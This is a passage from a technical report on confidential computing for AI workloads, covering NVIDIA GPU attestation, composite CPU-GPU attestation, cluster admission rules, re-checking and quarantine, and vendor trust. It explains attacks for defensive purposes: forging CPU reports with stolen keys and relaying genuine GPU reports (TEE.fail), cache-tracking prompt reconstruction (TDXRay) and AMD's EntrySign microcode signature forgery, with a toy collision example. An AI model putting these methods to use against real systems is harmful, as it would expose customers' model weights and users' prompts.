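Gu and colleagues tested how well the GPU's protection works once it is on. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight 80 GB H100s. The platform could not protect several GPUs together, so they used two CVMs, each with one GPU and 64 GB of memory. The CVMs ran different versions of Linux and of NVIDIA's driver.

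They first tested the firewall by trying to read the GPU's control registers, which the host can normally read through a 16 MB range of addresses. Their program read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads per pass, with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
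| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields with visible values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that the firewall works. But a zero could mean that the GPU is hiding a register, that no register exists at that address, or that the register contains zero. The scan also only read the fields, so it does not show which ones the host could change.

Gu and colleagues could not determine what most of the 1,042 remaining fields do, because NVIDIA does not publish the registers' specifications. Some presumably let the operator manage the GPU. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain what each exposed field is for and why it must stay visible.

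They then examined how data travels between the CVM and the GPU. On this platform the GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area that the host can also read. The sender has to encrypt or sign everything it puts there. By changing NVIDIA's open-source driver code and recording its activity, the group traced six paths:

| Path | What was protected | What the host could still see or change |
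|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing, which hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors by programs | Contents of the error reports | A pointer that moves with each new error |
| Automatic sharing of memory between CPU and GPU | Most commands and all progress signals after setup | The queue used for setup, though SEC2 checks signatures on its commands |
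| Erasing memory | Signatures prevent changes to the commands | The commands themselves and the signals that they have finished |
| CUDA, the software that runs AI programs on the GPU | Unknown | Unknown |

For the first path, the group matched its recordings against 1,588 command types. The host could not read or forge the contents, but it might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions. Encrypting the headers as well would fix this. For the second path, the group timed 4,394 transfers and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. The group suggests making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

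The signals that the GPU has finished erasing memory are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. A dishonest host might use this to falsely signal to the driver that the erasure has finished. The group could not find out why SEC2 cannot encrypt data.

None of these tests extracted a model's weights or a user's prompts. But weights and prompts travel through CUDA, the path the group could examine least, because the relevant parts of NVIDIA's software are closed source. The group could see which keys CUDA requested but could only infer how CUDA used them. The group reported its findings to NVIDIA's security team.

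An attestation report would not reveal interference with these queues and signals. The host can change them without altering the GPU's firmware or measured settings, so all 64 records would still match.

### Memory tests and repairs

According to an NVIDIA overview, its recent GPUs can correct single-bit memory errors, contain the damage from larger ones, and stop using memory that has begun to fail. The overview's list of memory-error features does not include a start-up test of every memory cell. The firmware may run one anyway, but a customer would need evidence of the result. Erasing the memory at reset does not test it, because erasing writes to every cell without having to read the values back.

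The main repair method is row remapping, which uses the spare rows described earlier for the A6000. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, a GPU can permanently replace up to 512 rows. If a bank has already had eight rows replaced for uncorrectable errors and needs another replacement, the GPU raises a failure flag. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* requires a separate diagnostic program to confirm the failure before the GPU qualifies for return.

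On some Blackwell GPUs, after two replacements in the same memory bank, the next uncorrectable error there makes the GPU try to swap the whole memory channel for a spare, if it has one. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* says the swap takes effect after a reboot.

At least one kind of memory repair changes the measurements in a GPU's attestation report. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by changing fuses. NVIDIA warned customers that GPUs repaired this way could fail attestation with five older driver versions, and recommended upgrading to version 550.127.05 or later. Record 3 in the example above could be such a case. The old manifest allows only 221, the value for an unrepaired GPU, while a newer one might also allow 638.

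The warning shows that a repair can look like tampering. After repeated false alarms, an operator may start to ignore alarms, and a dishonest operator could blame a real mismatch on a repair. A customer can avoid both problems by requiring the newer driver, because a repaired GPU should pass the check with it.

Row replacements are probably not among the measurements that must match a manifest. Different GPUs need different rows replaced, so a hash of one GPU's replacements would rarely match another's, and NVIDIA could not list every combination in advance. The GPU could report the number of replacements separately, but the repair documents do not mention attestation.

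The kernel documentation lists error correction, along with confidential mode, among the settings that the FSP can change without a firmware update. A customer who cares about silent errors in a long training run should therefore ask whether the attestation report shows that error correction is on.

### Why in-package memory still needs checking

The H100 has no removable memory modules, so an attacker with physical access cannot use the BadRAM method of rewriting a module's SPD chip. Probing the H100's memory would also risk destroying the GPU. NVIDIA considers this protection strong enough to leave the memory unencrypted.

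NVIDIA treats memory outside the GPU package differently. On the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server GPU with separate memory chips on its board, it encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory. Encryption alone would not stop an interposer from dropping writes, as DDRop showed on CPUs.

Packaging protects the wires to the GPU's memory, but firmware controls how the GPU uses that memory. If a firmware bug caused a GPU with a repaired channel to use the wrong address mapping, two addresses could reach the same memory cell even though nobody had opened the package. The firmware would still have a valid signature, and the measurements would match because NVIDIA would have approved both the firmware and the repair. Only a test that writes to memory and reads it back, like the alias check for host memory, would find the overlap.

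### Changes in Blackwell and Rubin

With the H100, encrypting and copying data through the shared area takes processor time. Blackwell GPUs can use two newer standards instead. IDE encrypts the link between the CPU and the GPU in hardware, and TDISP lets a CVM accept a device into its protected environment. The GPU can then read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support these standards.

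Direct access could close many of the gaps that Gu and colleagues found, because queues and signals would no longer have to be in memory that the host can read. It also makes attestation more important. A GPU with malicious firmware can already misuse whatever the customer sends it, but with direct access it might also read or change other data in the CVM. The CVM therefore has to check the GPU's identity and measurements before granting access.

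The software for this was still incomplete in early 2026. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used the shared area on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux added initial support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. A customer who rents a Blackwell GPU should therefore ask which method the server uses.

Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which Hopper does not.

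NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers SPDM attestation for the Rubin generation's new NVLink6 switch chip and ConnectX-9 network card. Reports from those devices do not cover the Rubin GPU, so a customer needs a separate GPU report and reference values for that GPU model.

### Accelerators from other companies

A customer would need the same kinds of evidence for an accelerator from AMD, Google, Amazon or Intel as for an H100: a certified device key, signed measurements and published reference values.

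AMD designed SEV-TIO and Intel designed TDX Connect to let their CPUs admit an accelerator to a CVM. Both use the open standards that Blackwell supports, so in principle they can work with accelerators from any company. A trusted component on the host checks the device's identity and measurements, and the CVM makes the final decision on whether to admit it. The accelerator's maker still chooses what to measure, so one chip could reveal far more about its configuration than another, even if both follow the standards.

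Intel also runs an attestation service that can check a CVM and its GPUs together. According to Intel (2026), it supports NVIDIA's H100 and B200. This gives customers an alternative to NVIDIA's own verifier, but NVIDIA still supplies the GPU's identity.

Google and Amazon mostly rent out their accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, through their own clouds, so the company that vouches for the chip is also the operator that the customer wants to check. The operator of a rented H100 would normally need NVIDIA's help to obtain a false device certificate. Comparable protection for a TPU or Trainium chip in its maker's cloud would require an outside party to examine how the company issues keys and approves firmware.

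Some AI accelerators other than GPUs also have trusted execution environments. Schambach and colleagues list AI processors from Graphcore, a smaller chip company, as examples alongside NVIDIA's GPUs.

### Checking a GPU while it runs

A GPU program can have the right hash when it loads and still be compromised while it runs. If the program does not check the length of its input, an attacker may be able to overwrite part of its memory and make it run other code. A load-time check cannot detect this because the program's file has not changed.

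*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) records the paths that programs take through their own code and compares them with maps of the permitted paths. Because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, it records one path for each set of 32 threads that execute in lockstep. It also links every GPU program to the point in the CPU program that started it. This can expose an attacker who swaps one approved program for another, a change that checking hashes alone would miss.

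In a test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for uses such as robots, WarpGuard detected a reproduced attack that redirects a GPU program. The method depends on a trustworthy operating system and GPU driver, so on a rented server it would have to run inside a CVM that had already passed attestation.

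## Joining the reports of CPUs, GPUs and switches into one cluster

A GPU's attestation report shows that a genuine GPU runs approved firmware with its protection switched on, but not which computer the GPU is in. Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap with TEE.fail, the attack that steals CPU attestation keys by recording memory traffic. They signed a false CPU report with a stolen key, then presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if the GPU were their own.

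In a test, two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged software inside TDX virtual machines, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. One was a tool for hosting code notebooks and the other a chat interface for a language model. A user of the chat interface would have received reports with valid signatures, even though the operator could have read every prompt.

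The verifier had assumed that two valid reports arriving together came from the same machine. A cluster's customer relies on this assumption for thousands of devices, and needs evidence that particular CPUs, GPUs, switches and network cards are connected to each other.

### What ties two reports together

The simplest way to link the reports is for the CPU and the GPU to include the same nonce in their signed reports. This rules out old reports, but an attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU in another building and return that GPU's report.

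Session keys give a stronger link. Before a CVM sends data to a GPU, the two exchange public values and calculate shared encryption keys from them. Suppose the GPU's report includes a hash of the value the GPU sent, and the CPU's report includes a hash of the value the CVM received. If the hashes match, the GPU that signed the report is the one that can decrypt the CVM's data. If a dishonest host connected the CVM to a fake GPU and fetched a report from a genuine one, the hashes would differ, and the verifier would withhold the key to the model.

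The host could still relay the encrypted traffic to a genuine GPU at a site where someone plans to open the chip's package. To detect this, the verifier needs to know the physical topology (which devices belong together). A trusted person can record this when installing a server by listing the permanent identity of each CPU, GPU, switch chip and network card.

| What the verifier checks | Old GPU report | Fake GPU with a relayed report | Genuine GPU at another site | CPU report signed with a stolen key |
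|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nonce | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Nonce and session keys | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Nonce, session keys and device list | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected, unless the key came from a listed CPU |

Session keys alone would probably not have stopped TEE.fail, because someone with a stolen CPU key can write any hash into a false report, including one that matches a session with a distant GPU. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying where the hardware is, or accepting only particular CPUs at secure sites. Several blockchain projects that rely on trusted execution environments are adopting these measures.

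*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes another way to detect a relayed report when both programs run in trusted execution environments on one machine. Each program derives a secret key that only that machine can produce. One encrypts the verifier's nonce, and the other has to decrypt it. Decryption fails if an attacker has forwarded the request to a different machine. A CPU from Intel and a GPU from NVIDIA don't start with a shared secret, so they have to agree on one through a key exchange.

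The key that protects the customer's connection must also belong to the CVM that the verifier approved. Otherwise, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains, a server could prove its identity, pass along valid attestation evidence from a different machine, read the customer's request and forward it to the genuine service. The customer would get the right answer and have no reason to suspect that another server had read the request.

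### Composite attestation

Composite attestation combines the results for several components into one signed result. Intel Trust Authority, a service that does this, covers a TDX virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs per request. Software on the server collects the CPU's and GPUs' reports separately. The service verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPUs' reports to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own result.

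The customer receives an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and details for each one. In one of Intel's sample results, the first GPU passes and the second has mismatched firmware versions, so the overall result is a fail. The customer can use the details to decide whether to quarantine only the second GPU.

In Intel's samples, the GPUs share a nonce, but no entry shows that they share a session with the CVM. Intel also allows the GPU to be in a remote server, as long as its driver runs on that server. A favourable result therefore means that every component passed, but the customer needs other evidence that the components are connected.

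Intel's service also depends on NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel offers a verifier that runs locally, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. After a power cut, a cluster of 576 servers might send hundreds of requests within minutes, and Intel warns that NVIDIA may limit requests from customers who have not supplied an access key.

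NVIDIA's own service can also check a GPU report together with measurements from SEV-SNP or TDX.

A design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts a hash of the GPU's report inside the CPU's TDX report. It uses a hash because the TDX report's field for custom data holds only 64 bytes, too few for a whole GPU report. Anyone who swapped the GPU report afterwards would have to change the hash, which would invalidate the CPU's signature. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing software containers across many protected servers, also includes GPU evidence in a combined report for each server.

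Nesting shows that the CVM included this GPU report. It is good evidence that the two are connected only if the CVM's software rejects reports from any GPU with which it has no open session. The verifier can confirm this from the CVM's measurements if it knows what the approved software does.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for composite results, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). It adds an entry, missing from Intel's samples, that records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". The entry can be true, false or unknown, but it is optional, and the draft does not specify what proof a verifier needs before setting it to true. The draft also includes a temporary public key that the customer can use to encrypt secrets for the approved CVM.

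Under the draft's all-or-nothing rule, the customer should release secrets only if every component passes and the verifier has established that they are connected. The draft also assumes that the hardware never changes after setup and that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. The NVLink assumption rules out the usual way of running a large model, in which GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. Kostal and colleagues kept both assumptions in their July 2026 revision.

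An overall pass can also hide important details. In the sample result from Kostal and colleagues, the CPU's status is favourable even though its security firmware is out of date and two Intel security advisories apply to it. The sample is only an illustration, but a verifier's default policy may be more lenient than a customer wants, so an AI developer should set its own minimum versions.

### Assigning a GPU to a virtual machine

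The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) builds much of the connection between CPU and GPU into the hardware. Intel's version, TDX Connect, and AMD's version, SEV-TIO, rely on a security manager that the host's operating system does not control. This manager is the TDX module on Intel and the security processor on AMD.

The process has five steps:

1. The security manager opens an SPDM session with the device, and the two agree on keys.
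2. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link uses the keys to encrypt traffic.
3. The CVM requests a lock on the device's settings.
4. The CVM examines the device's certificates, measurements and settings.
5. If the CVM accepts the device, the device can access the CVM's private memory directly.

Because the lock comes first, the host cannot change the settings after the check, as it could with AMD's routing check.

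The host's operating system could in principle set up link encryption itself. But according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, the reason to use the security manager is that a CVM can later use it to confirm that the device can be trusted. The CVM has no reason to trust keys from the host. With the security manager's keys, the host gains little by relaying a report from another GPU, because that GPU is not at the other end of the encrypted link.

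Link encryption can have flaws too. In December 2025, Intel (2025) published three that its employees had found in its Xeon 6 processors. The flaws' names refer to traffic that arrives in a forbidden order or goes to the wrong place. Intel rated them low severity because exploiting them takes a complicated attack by someone who already controls the host's software.

### What is available

Linux is adding support for TDISP in stages. The link encryption in Linux 6.19 is for AMD processors. Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* (February 2026) proposes code that lets a CVM lock and accept a device, which is the second of four planned phases. The third phase adds protected memory access, and the fourth adds checks of the device's certificates and measurements. With only the second phase in place, a CVM could accept a device that Linux has no standard way to check, so the customer would need separate software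 to check it.

Intel has taken longer with TDX Connect. It announced that its Xeon 6 hardware supported the feature but that the software would probably follow later in 2025. In October 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) still described TDX Connect as a future capability, although both authors work at Intel. In a December advisory, Intel said it expected the first production release with version 2.1 of the TDX module. In March 2026, *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed Linux code for link encryption, which is only the first part of TDX Connect.

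Most customers therefore still use the older method, in which the CVM and the GPU copy encrypted data through shared memory. NVIDIA's options differ in how many GPUs one CVM can use and how it protects the traffic between them:

| GPUs in one CVM | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 | None | Supported |
| Eight H100s or H200s, with four NVSwitches | Unencrypted | Supported, under the name Protected PCIe |
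| Eight B200s | Encrypted in hardware | Working by the time of driver version 590 |

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that on Hopper the CVM must take all eight GPUs and all four switches. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers software list both Hopper options. The B200 entry comes from a forum discussion, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, in which a user confirmed that eight-GPU systems work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes a system with encrypted NVLink, and customers check that system with a TDX report and a GPU report.

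The difference in encryption changes which reports a customer needs. On Hopper, a compromised switch chip could read the data passing between GPUs, so the switches' reports matter as much as the GPUs'. On Blackwell, a compromised switch would see only encrypted data but could still interrupt the job.

### The Vera Rubin rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, NVLink 6 switches, ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 processors for networking and storage into a single machine. NVIDIA says the platform is in full production and its protection covers the whole rack. In its technical description, NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment.

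StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that this protection covers CPUs, GPUs and all NVLink connections, and that every bus encrypts the data it carries. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same speed as without encryption. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* mentions hardware attestation and lists 11 cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

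Encryption alone would not reveal a missing write to the rack's removable CPU memory, so a customer should also ask whether the CPUs check for memory aliases at start-up and can detect old data.

Attesting an NVL72 rack is harder than attesting its parts, because valid reports from individual chips don't prove that the chips are in the same rack. A customer could collect 108 valid CPU and GPU reports, with 107 from the rack and one from a GPU elsewhere. Intel's composite service would not solve this, because it handles eight GPUs at a time and is built around TDX, a feature of Intel CPUs, while the NVL72 uses NVIDIA's own CPUs.

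In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a talk on this problem. They described the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system, and listed several obstacles that the industry has yet to overcome:

- **Inconsistent implementations.** Two devices can both support attestation but report different things in different formats. NVIDIA's own GPUs and network cards, for example, have used different formats for reference values.
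- **Gaps in policy standards.** Verifiers can receive the same evidence and reach different conclusions, for example about whether outdated firmware is acceptable.
- **Binding.** Separate components need a secure link to each other, so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a device.

NVIDIA has a solution for confidential computing across several servers, according to the same announcement. But its engineers still considered binding an open problem around when the rack went into production. A customer should therefore ask for a report from each device and evidence of the links between them.

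### Fleet Intelligence and out-of-band attestation

NVIDIA also uses attestation to help operators manage their own hardware. Its free Fleet Intelligence service monitors GPUs for overheating, memory errors and inconsistent firmware. An open-source program on each server collects this information and sends it to NVIDIA. The program also requests signed measurements from the GPUs, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand.

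NVIDIA's service supports monitoring on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation only on the last two. The operator of a cluster of H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, can therefore use the service to find failing GPUs but not to check their firmware.

The daily check helps an honest operator find a server that missed an update. It is less useful to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the collecting program runs on the operator's host and a dishonest operator could forward its requests to a different GPU. A GPU could also run altered firmware for most of a day between checks.

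Out-of-band attestation reaches a device through the server's management hardware instead of the host's operating system. For instance, the baseboard management controller could send SPDM requests to a GPU while the main processors are off. This lets an operator check a server before installing any software on it, and a compromised operating system cannot interfere with the check. However, the report is not linked to a CVM, because one might not exist yet. The management controller also usually belongs to the operator.

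A GPU can produce valid reports both for infrastructure checks and for protecting a customer's data. Kostal and colleagues include an entry that records the purpose, to keep someone from passing off one kind of report as the other. A customer about to release model weights should reject a GPU result intended only for infrastructure checks.

### An admission rule for one server

A verifier needs a fixed rule for deciding whether a server may receive the key to a model's weights. For a server with eight GPUs, two switch chips and ten network cards, the rule could be:

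| Part | What the verifier requires |
|---|---|
| Identities | Every certificate chain is valid and unrevoked, and every device is on the installation list for this server |
| Freshness | The CPU and GPU reports contain the current nonce |
| Host memory | On AMD, the alias-check bit is 1. On Intel, the TDX report is valid, since TDX does not start after a failed alias check |
| Host firmware | All versions meet the customer's minimum, and debug mode is off |
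| CVM | The launch measurement matches approved software that checks the GPU driver before loading it |
| GPUs | All eight reports match their reference values, with confidential mode on and developer mode off |
| Switch chips and network cards | Every listed device returns a signed report that matches its reference values |
| Connections | The CPU's report includes a hash of the GPUs' reports and session keys |

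The server has to meet every requirement. A missing report counts as a failure, because otherwise an operator could hide a bad network card by leaving out its report. An "unknown" result about whether the devices are connected should also count as a failure.

If a GPU's report does not include its session key, the driver in the CVM can link the report to the session. In SPDM, a device can sign both the key exchange and its measurements, so the driver can confirm that the same device signed both. The verifier then relies on the CVM's measurements for evidence that the CVM is running the approved driver.

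Reports from switch chips and network cards may arrive only through the management controller, which gives weaker evidence that these devices belong to this server. For network cards, a customer can reduce the risk by having the CVM encrypt all traffic before it leaves the server. A bad card could then interrupt the traffic but not read it.

Once the server passes, the verifier encrypts the model key with a public key from the CPU's report. Only the approved CVM can decrypt it, even if the operator copies the encrypted key to another machine.

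The servers in a large job also need to trust each other. If each of 576 servers checked every other one directly, 165,600 pairs would have to exchange reports. With a common verifier, each server needs only one admission check, after which it can show the others a signed result. That result should include the server's connection key, so that an unapproved machine cannot reuse it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* includes a mode that confirms a batch of connections with one attestation, which reduces the work further.

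### When to check again

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. That may be enough for a job that lasts an hour, but a training run can last for months, and several events should trigger a new check:

| Event | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| The host restarts | A full admission check |
| Someone replaces a memory module or processor | A full check and an inspection. For a processor, also an updated device list |
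| A GPU resets, or someone replaces it | A new GPU report, new session keys and a new CPU report that covers both |
| Someone updates firmware without a restart | A new report from the updated component |
| A manufacturer revokes a certificate or firmware version | A comparison of the stored reports with the new list |
| The CVM moves to another server | A full check of the new server |
| The result expires | New reports with a new nonce |

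A new check is easiest to enforce after a restart, because the CVM loses the contents of its memory and has to request the model key again, which the verifier can refuse. Replacing a memory module normally means switching the server off, so the CVM has to request the key again in that case too. Adding a GPU to a running machine does not require a restart, and Kostal and colleagues write that operators must block such changes because the earlier attestation result no longer describes the machine.

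Firmware updates increasingly happen without a restart. In June 2026, Hansen submitted Linux code that updates the TDX module while the machine is running (*x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*). Users wanted this to install security fixes without interrupting their work. But the TDX module is part of what the customer's verifier approved, so the verifier has to request a new report after the update.

If a later check fails, the verifier cannot take back a key it has already released. It can withhold new keys and signal the other servers to stop sending data, but it cannot undo any copying the compromised server has already done. This is a reason to run checks before the most sensitive steps, such as loading a new version of the weights, as well as at fixed times.

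The expiry time limits how long others will rely on an old result. One of Intel's sample results is valid for five minutes, and the sample from Kostal and colleagues for eight hours. On a 576-server cluster, a five-minute limit would require nearly 7,000 full checks an hour. An eight-hour limit would require 72, but a server could remain approved for nearly eight hours after someone tampered with it.

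### One false failure in a thousand

Suppose that a sound device fails its check 0.1% of the time, perhaps because a connection times out or a reference value is out of date. Suppose too that these failures are independent. A single device passes 99.9% of the time, and the chance that all 108 GPUs and CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack pass is

0.999^108 = 0.898

so the whole rack passes about 90% of the time. For 100 racks the chance is

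0.999^10,800 = 0.00002

or about 1 in 49,000. An operator who waited for every device to pass at once would almost never start the cluster, even if nobody had tampered with anything. Switches and network cards would lower the odds further.

On average, about 11 of the 10,800 devices would fail in each round, so daily checks would give staff about 11 false alarms a day to investigate.

Real tampering would be hard to tell from false alarms. If someone had altered one device in 100,000 and the check always caught it, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Staff who had seen a hundred harmless failures might well restart the next failing device without investigating it.

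Repeating a failed check removes most of the false alarms caused by timeouts. If the two attempts are independent, a sound device fails both only once in a million times, and all 10,800 devices pass within two attempts 98.9% of the time. A repaired GPU whose new measurement is missing from the manifest will fail every retry until someone updates the reference values.

Retries also help an attacker if the check sometimes misses tampering. If a memory test catches an altered module 90% of the time, a server with that module has a 10% chance of passing one attempt and a 19% chance of passing at least one of two. The verifier should therefore allow retries for missing answers and timeouts but treat a failed memory test or a wrong measurement as a reason to investigate.

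### Quarantine, exceptions and updates

A failure takes more hardware out of service when the quarantined unit is larger. If one failed device disqualifies its whole rack, about 10 of the 100 racks, containing roughly 740 GPUs, will be unavailable after each round. If the operator can isolate one CPU and the two GPUs that share its memory, the same failures will idle only about 22 GPUs.

The smaller quarantine is safe only if the remaining devices stop exchanging data with the failed ones. On a rack where all the GPUs share NVLink, this means changing the switches' settings, giving the remaining GPUs new keys and checking the reduced group again. An all-or-nothing rule can still apply to this smaller group, which needs its own device list. Spare servers or racks would let the job continue while staff investigate.

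Some failures will need an exception, because operators cannot wait weeks for a manufacturer to correct a manifest. A safe exception covers one device, one measurement and one unexpected value, and expires after a few days. For example, it might allow one repaired GPU to report 638 instead of 221 for record 3. Bad signatures, wrong nonces and unlisted devices should never qualify, since an ordinary repair does not explain them.

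The customer, or someone the customer trusts, should approve these exceptions. If the operator can approve them on its own, it can admit any machine. Each exception should also appear in the signed result, so that other customers can decide whether to accept it.

Firmware updates cause many devices to fail attestation together, so the calculation above, which assumes independent failures, does not apply to them. One of Intel's example policies requires exactly driver version 590.48.01. If an operator with that policy installed a newer driver everywhere, every GPU would fail attestation at once. The verifier should receive and test the new reference values before the operator updates the first server.

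An operator that updates ten racks a day needs ten days to update 100, and the verifier has to accept both the old and new versions during that time. Afterwards it should reject the old version, or an attacker could reinstall it. If the update fixes a serious flaw, ten days may be too long to keep accepting unpatched machines. The customer could instead release keys only to racks that have the fix, starting with ten and adding ten more each day.

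## What vendor-signed firmware leaves unproved

Rejecting old firmware protects a cluster only if the new firmware deserves the customer's trust, and a verifier cannot judge that from a measurement. It can only confirm that a hash in the report equals a hash on the vendor's list. A customer might read three claims into that match:

| Claim | Does it follow from a matching measurement? |
|---|---|
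| The vendor released this code | Yes, if the vendor's signing key is safe and the device's signature check works |
| The code does what the vendor says it does | No, someone has to read or test the code |
| The code has no exploitable flaw | No, and even careful review can only make flaws less likely |

Suppose a vendor promises that its firmware erases all of a GPU's memory between customers, but a bug makes it skip the last 64 MB. The vendor calculates the reference value from the faulty file, so every GPU running it passes attestation. The AMD firmware in the Fabricked experiments also had a valid signature, though it never checked the lock on the memory routes.

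Code can also do exactly what the vendor says and still leak secrets. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2026 attack called TDXRay, which reconstructed, word for word, users' prompts to a language model inside a protected Intel virtual machine. The attack worked by tracking which parts of the processor's cache the model's text-splitting program used. It broke no encryption and changed no code, so the measurements would still have matched.

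A valid signature doesn't prove that a customer is running the same firmware as everyone else. A vendor could sign a special version for one customer's machines, by choice or under a court order, and add its hash to the list of approved firmware. The verifier would accept it like any other release.

### One company in every role

NVIDIA makes the H100, certifies its identity, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values, announces which certificates it has revoked, and runs a service that checks the reports. If NVIDIA makes a mistake in any of these roles, the customer has no independent source that would reveal it.

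Companies further down the supply chain cannot fill this gap. Red Hat acknowledges in *CVE-2024-36347*, its entry on an AMD flaw, that it has little or no visibility into the binary firmware it receives from other vendors. In most cases it only passes the files on to its customers.

Customers can run the verifier themselves, which changes one row of this table:

| Task | With NVIDIA's remote service | With a local verifier |
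|---|---|---|
| Certifying the GPU's identity | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Signing the firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Supplying the reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Announcing revoked certificates | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Comparing the report with the reference values | NVIDIA | The customer |

The change is still useful because the customer no longer has to trust NVIDIA's servers with the comparison, and an outage of the attestation service need not stop a job from starting. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA has also published the source code of its attestation tools, so the customer can read how the comparison works.

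A local verifier also lets the customer set a stricter policy, which is useful because verification services can be slow to account for newly disclosed flaws. According to Unmitigated Risk, research published in 2022 found that Intel machines with known flaws still received a "trusted" result months after the flaws became public.

In a sample result from Intel, the certificate chain for each GPU's report expires on the last day of 9999, while the chains for the reference values expire in 2027. A stolen GPU key will therefore never expire in practice, and only NVIDIA can revoke it.

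A customer can save copies of the reference values and notice if NVIDIA later changes them, but can't tell whether other customers received the same ones. The IETF wiki page on NVIDIA's service reproduces a complete reply. The reply contains the signed values, a hash, a date and a few labels, but nothing that proves the service sends every customer the same values.

### A flaw in the signature check

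AMD distributes signed patches for microcode, the code built into its processors. In 2024, Google researchers found a flaw, called EntrySign, that let them make AMD processors accept microcode AMD had never released. The flaw undermined even the first claim in the table above.

An AMD processor checks a patch by calculating a short value from its contents and confirming that AMD signed that value. This is safe only if nobody can find a second patch with the same value. A cryptographic hash has that property, but AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code, which protects data only against people who do not know its secret key.

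In a toy version, a patch consists of two numbers, and its value is 7 × the first number + the second, where 7 is the secret key. AMD signs a patch containing 30 and 55, which has the value 265. An attacker who knows the key and wants the first number to be 31 can easily work out that the second must be 48. Since 7 × 31 + 48 is also 265, AMD's signature fits the altered patch.

Every AMD processor needs the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip would defeat the check on all chips that share it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's explanation that AMD had used an example key from a public standards document, from the first Zen generation until at least the fourth. Google's researchers could forge both the patches and the public keys meant to verify them.

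Exploiting the flaw requires administrator rights on the host but not physical access, so the software adversary could do it. AMD rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and warns that malicious microcode could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on December 17. In January 2025, the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix in its release notes before AMD and Google were ready to announce it. The two companies disclosed the flaw on February 3, and Google held back the details until March 5 to give operators time to restore trust in their machines. In April, AMD added its Zen 5 processors to the list of those affected.

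### Restoring trust after the fix

AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the security processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load a patch. Otherwise, a malicious patch could load first and interfere with the repair.

The customer then needs proof that a particular machine has the fix. SEV-SNP reports contain version numbers for this purpose, and AMD raises the minimum as it repairs flaws. For third-generation EPYC processors, the minimum has risen at least twice since an AMD bulletin on a flaw in the INVD instruction:

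| Flaw | Date of the fixed firmware | Minimum SNP version |
|---|---|---|
| INVD instruction (CVE-2023-20592) | December 2023, as planned | 20 |
| Microcode signatures (CVE-2024-56161) | December 2024 | 24 |
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | December 2025 | 29, plus a mitigation bit |

A verifier that still used the 2023 rule would accept a machine on which anyone with administrator rights could load forged microcode.

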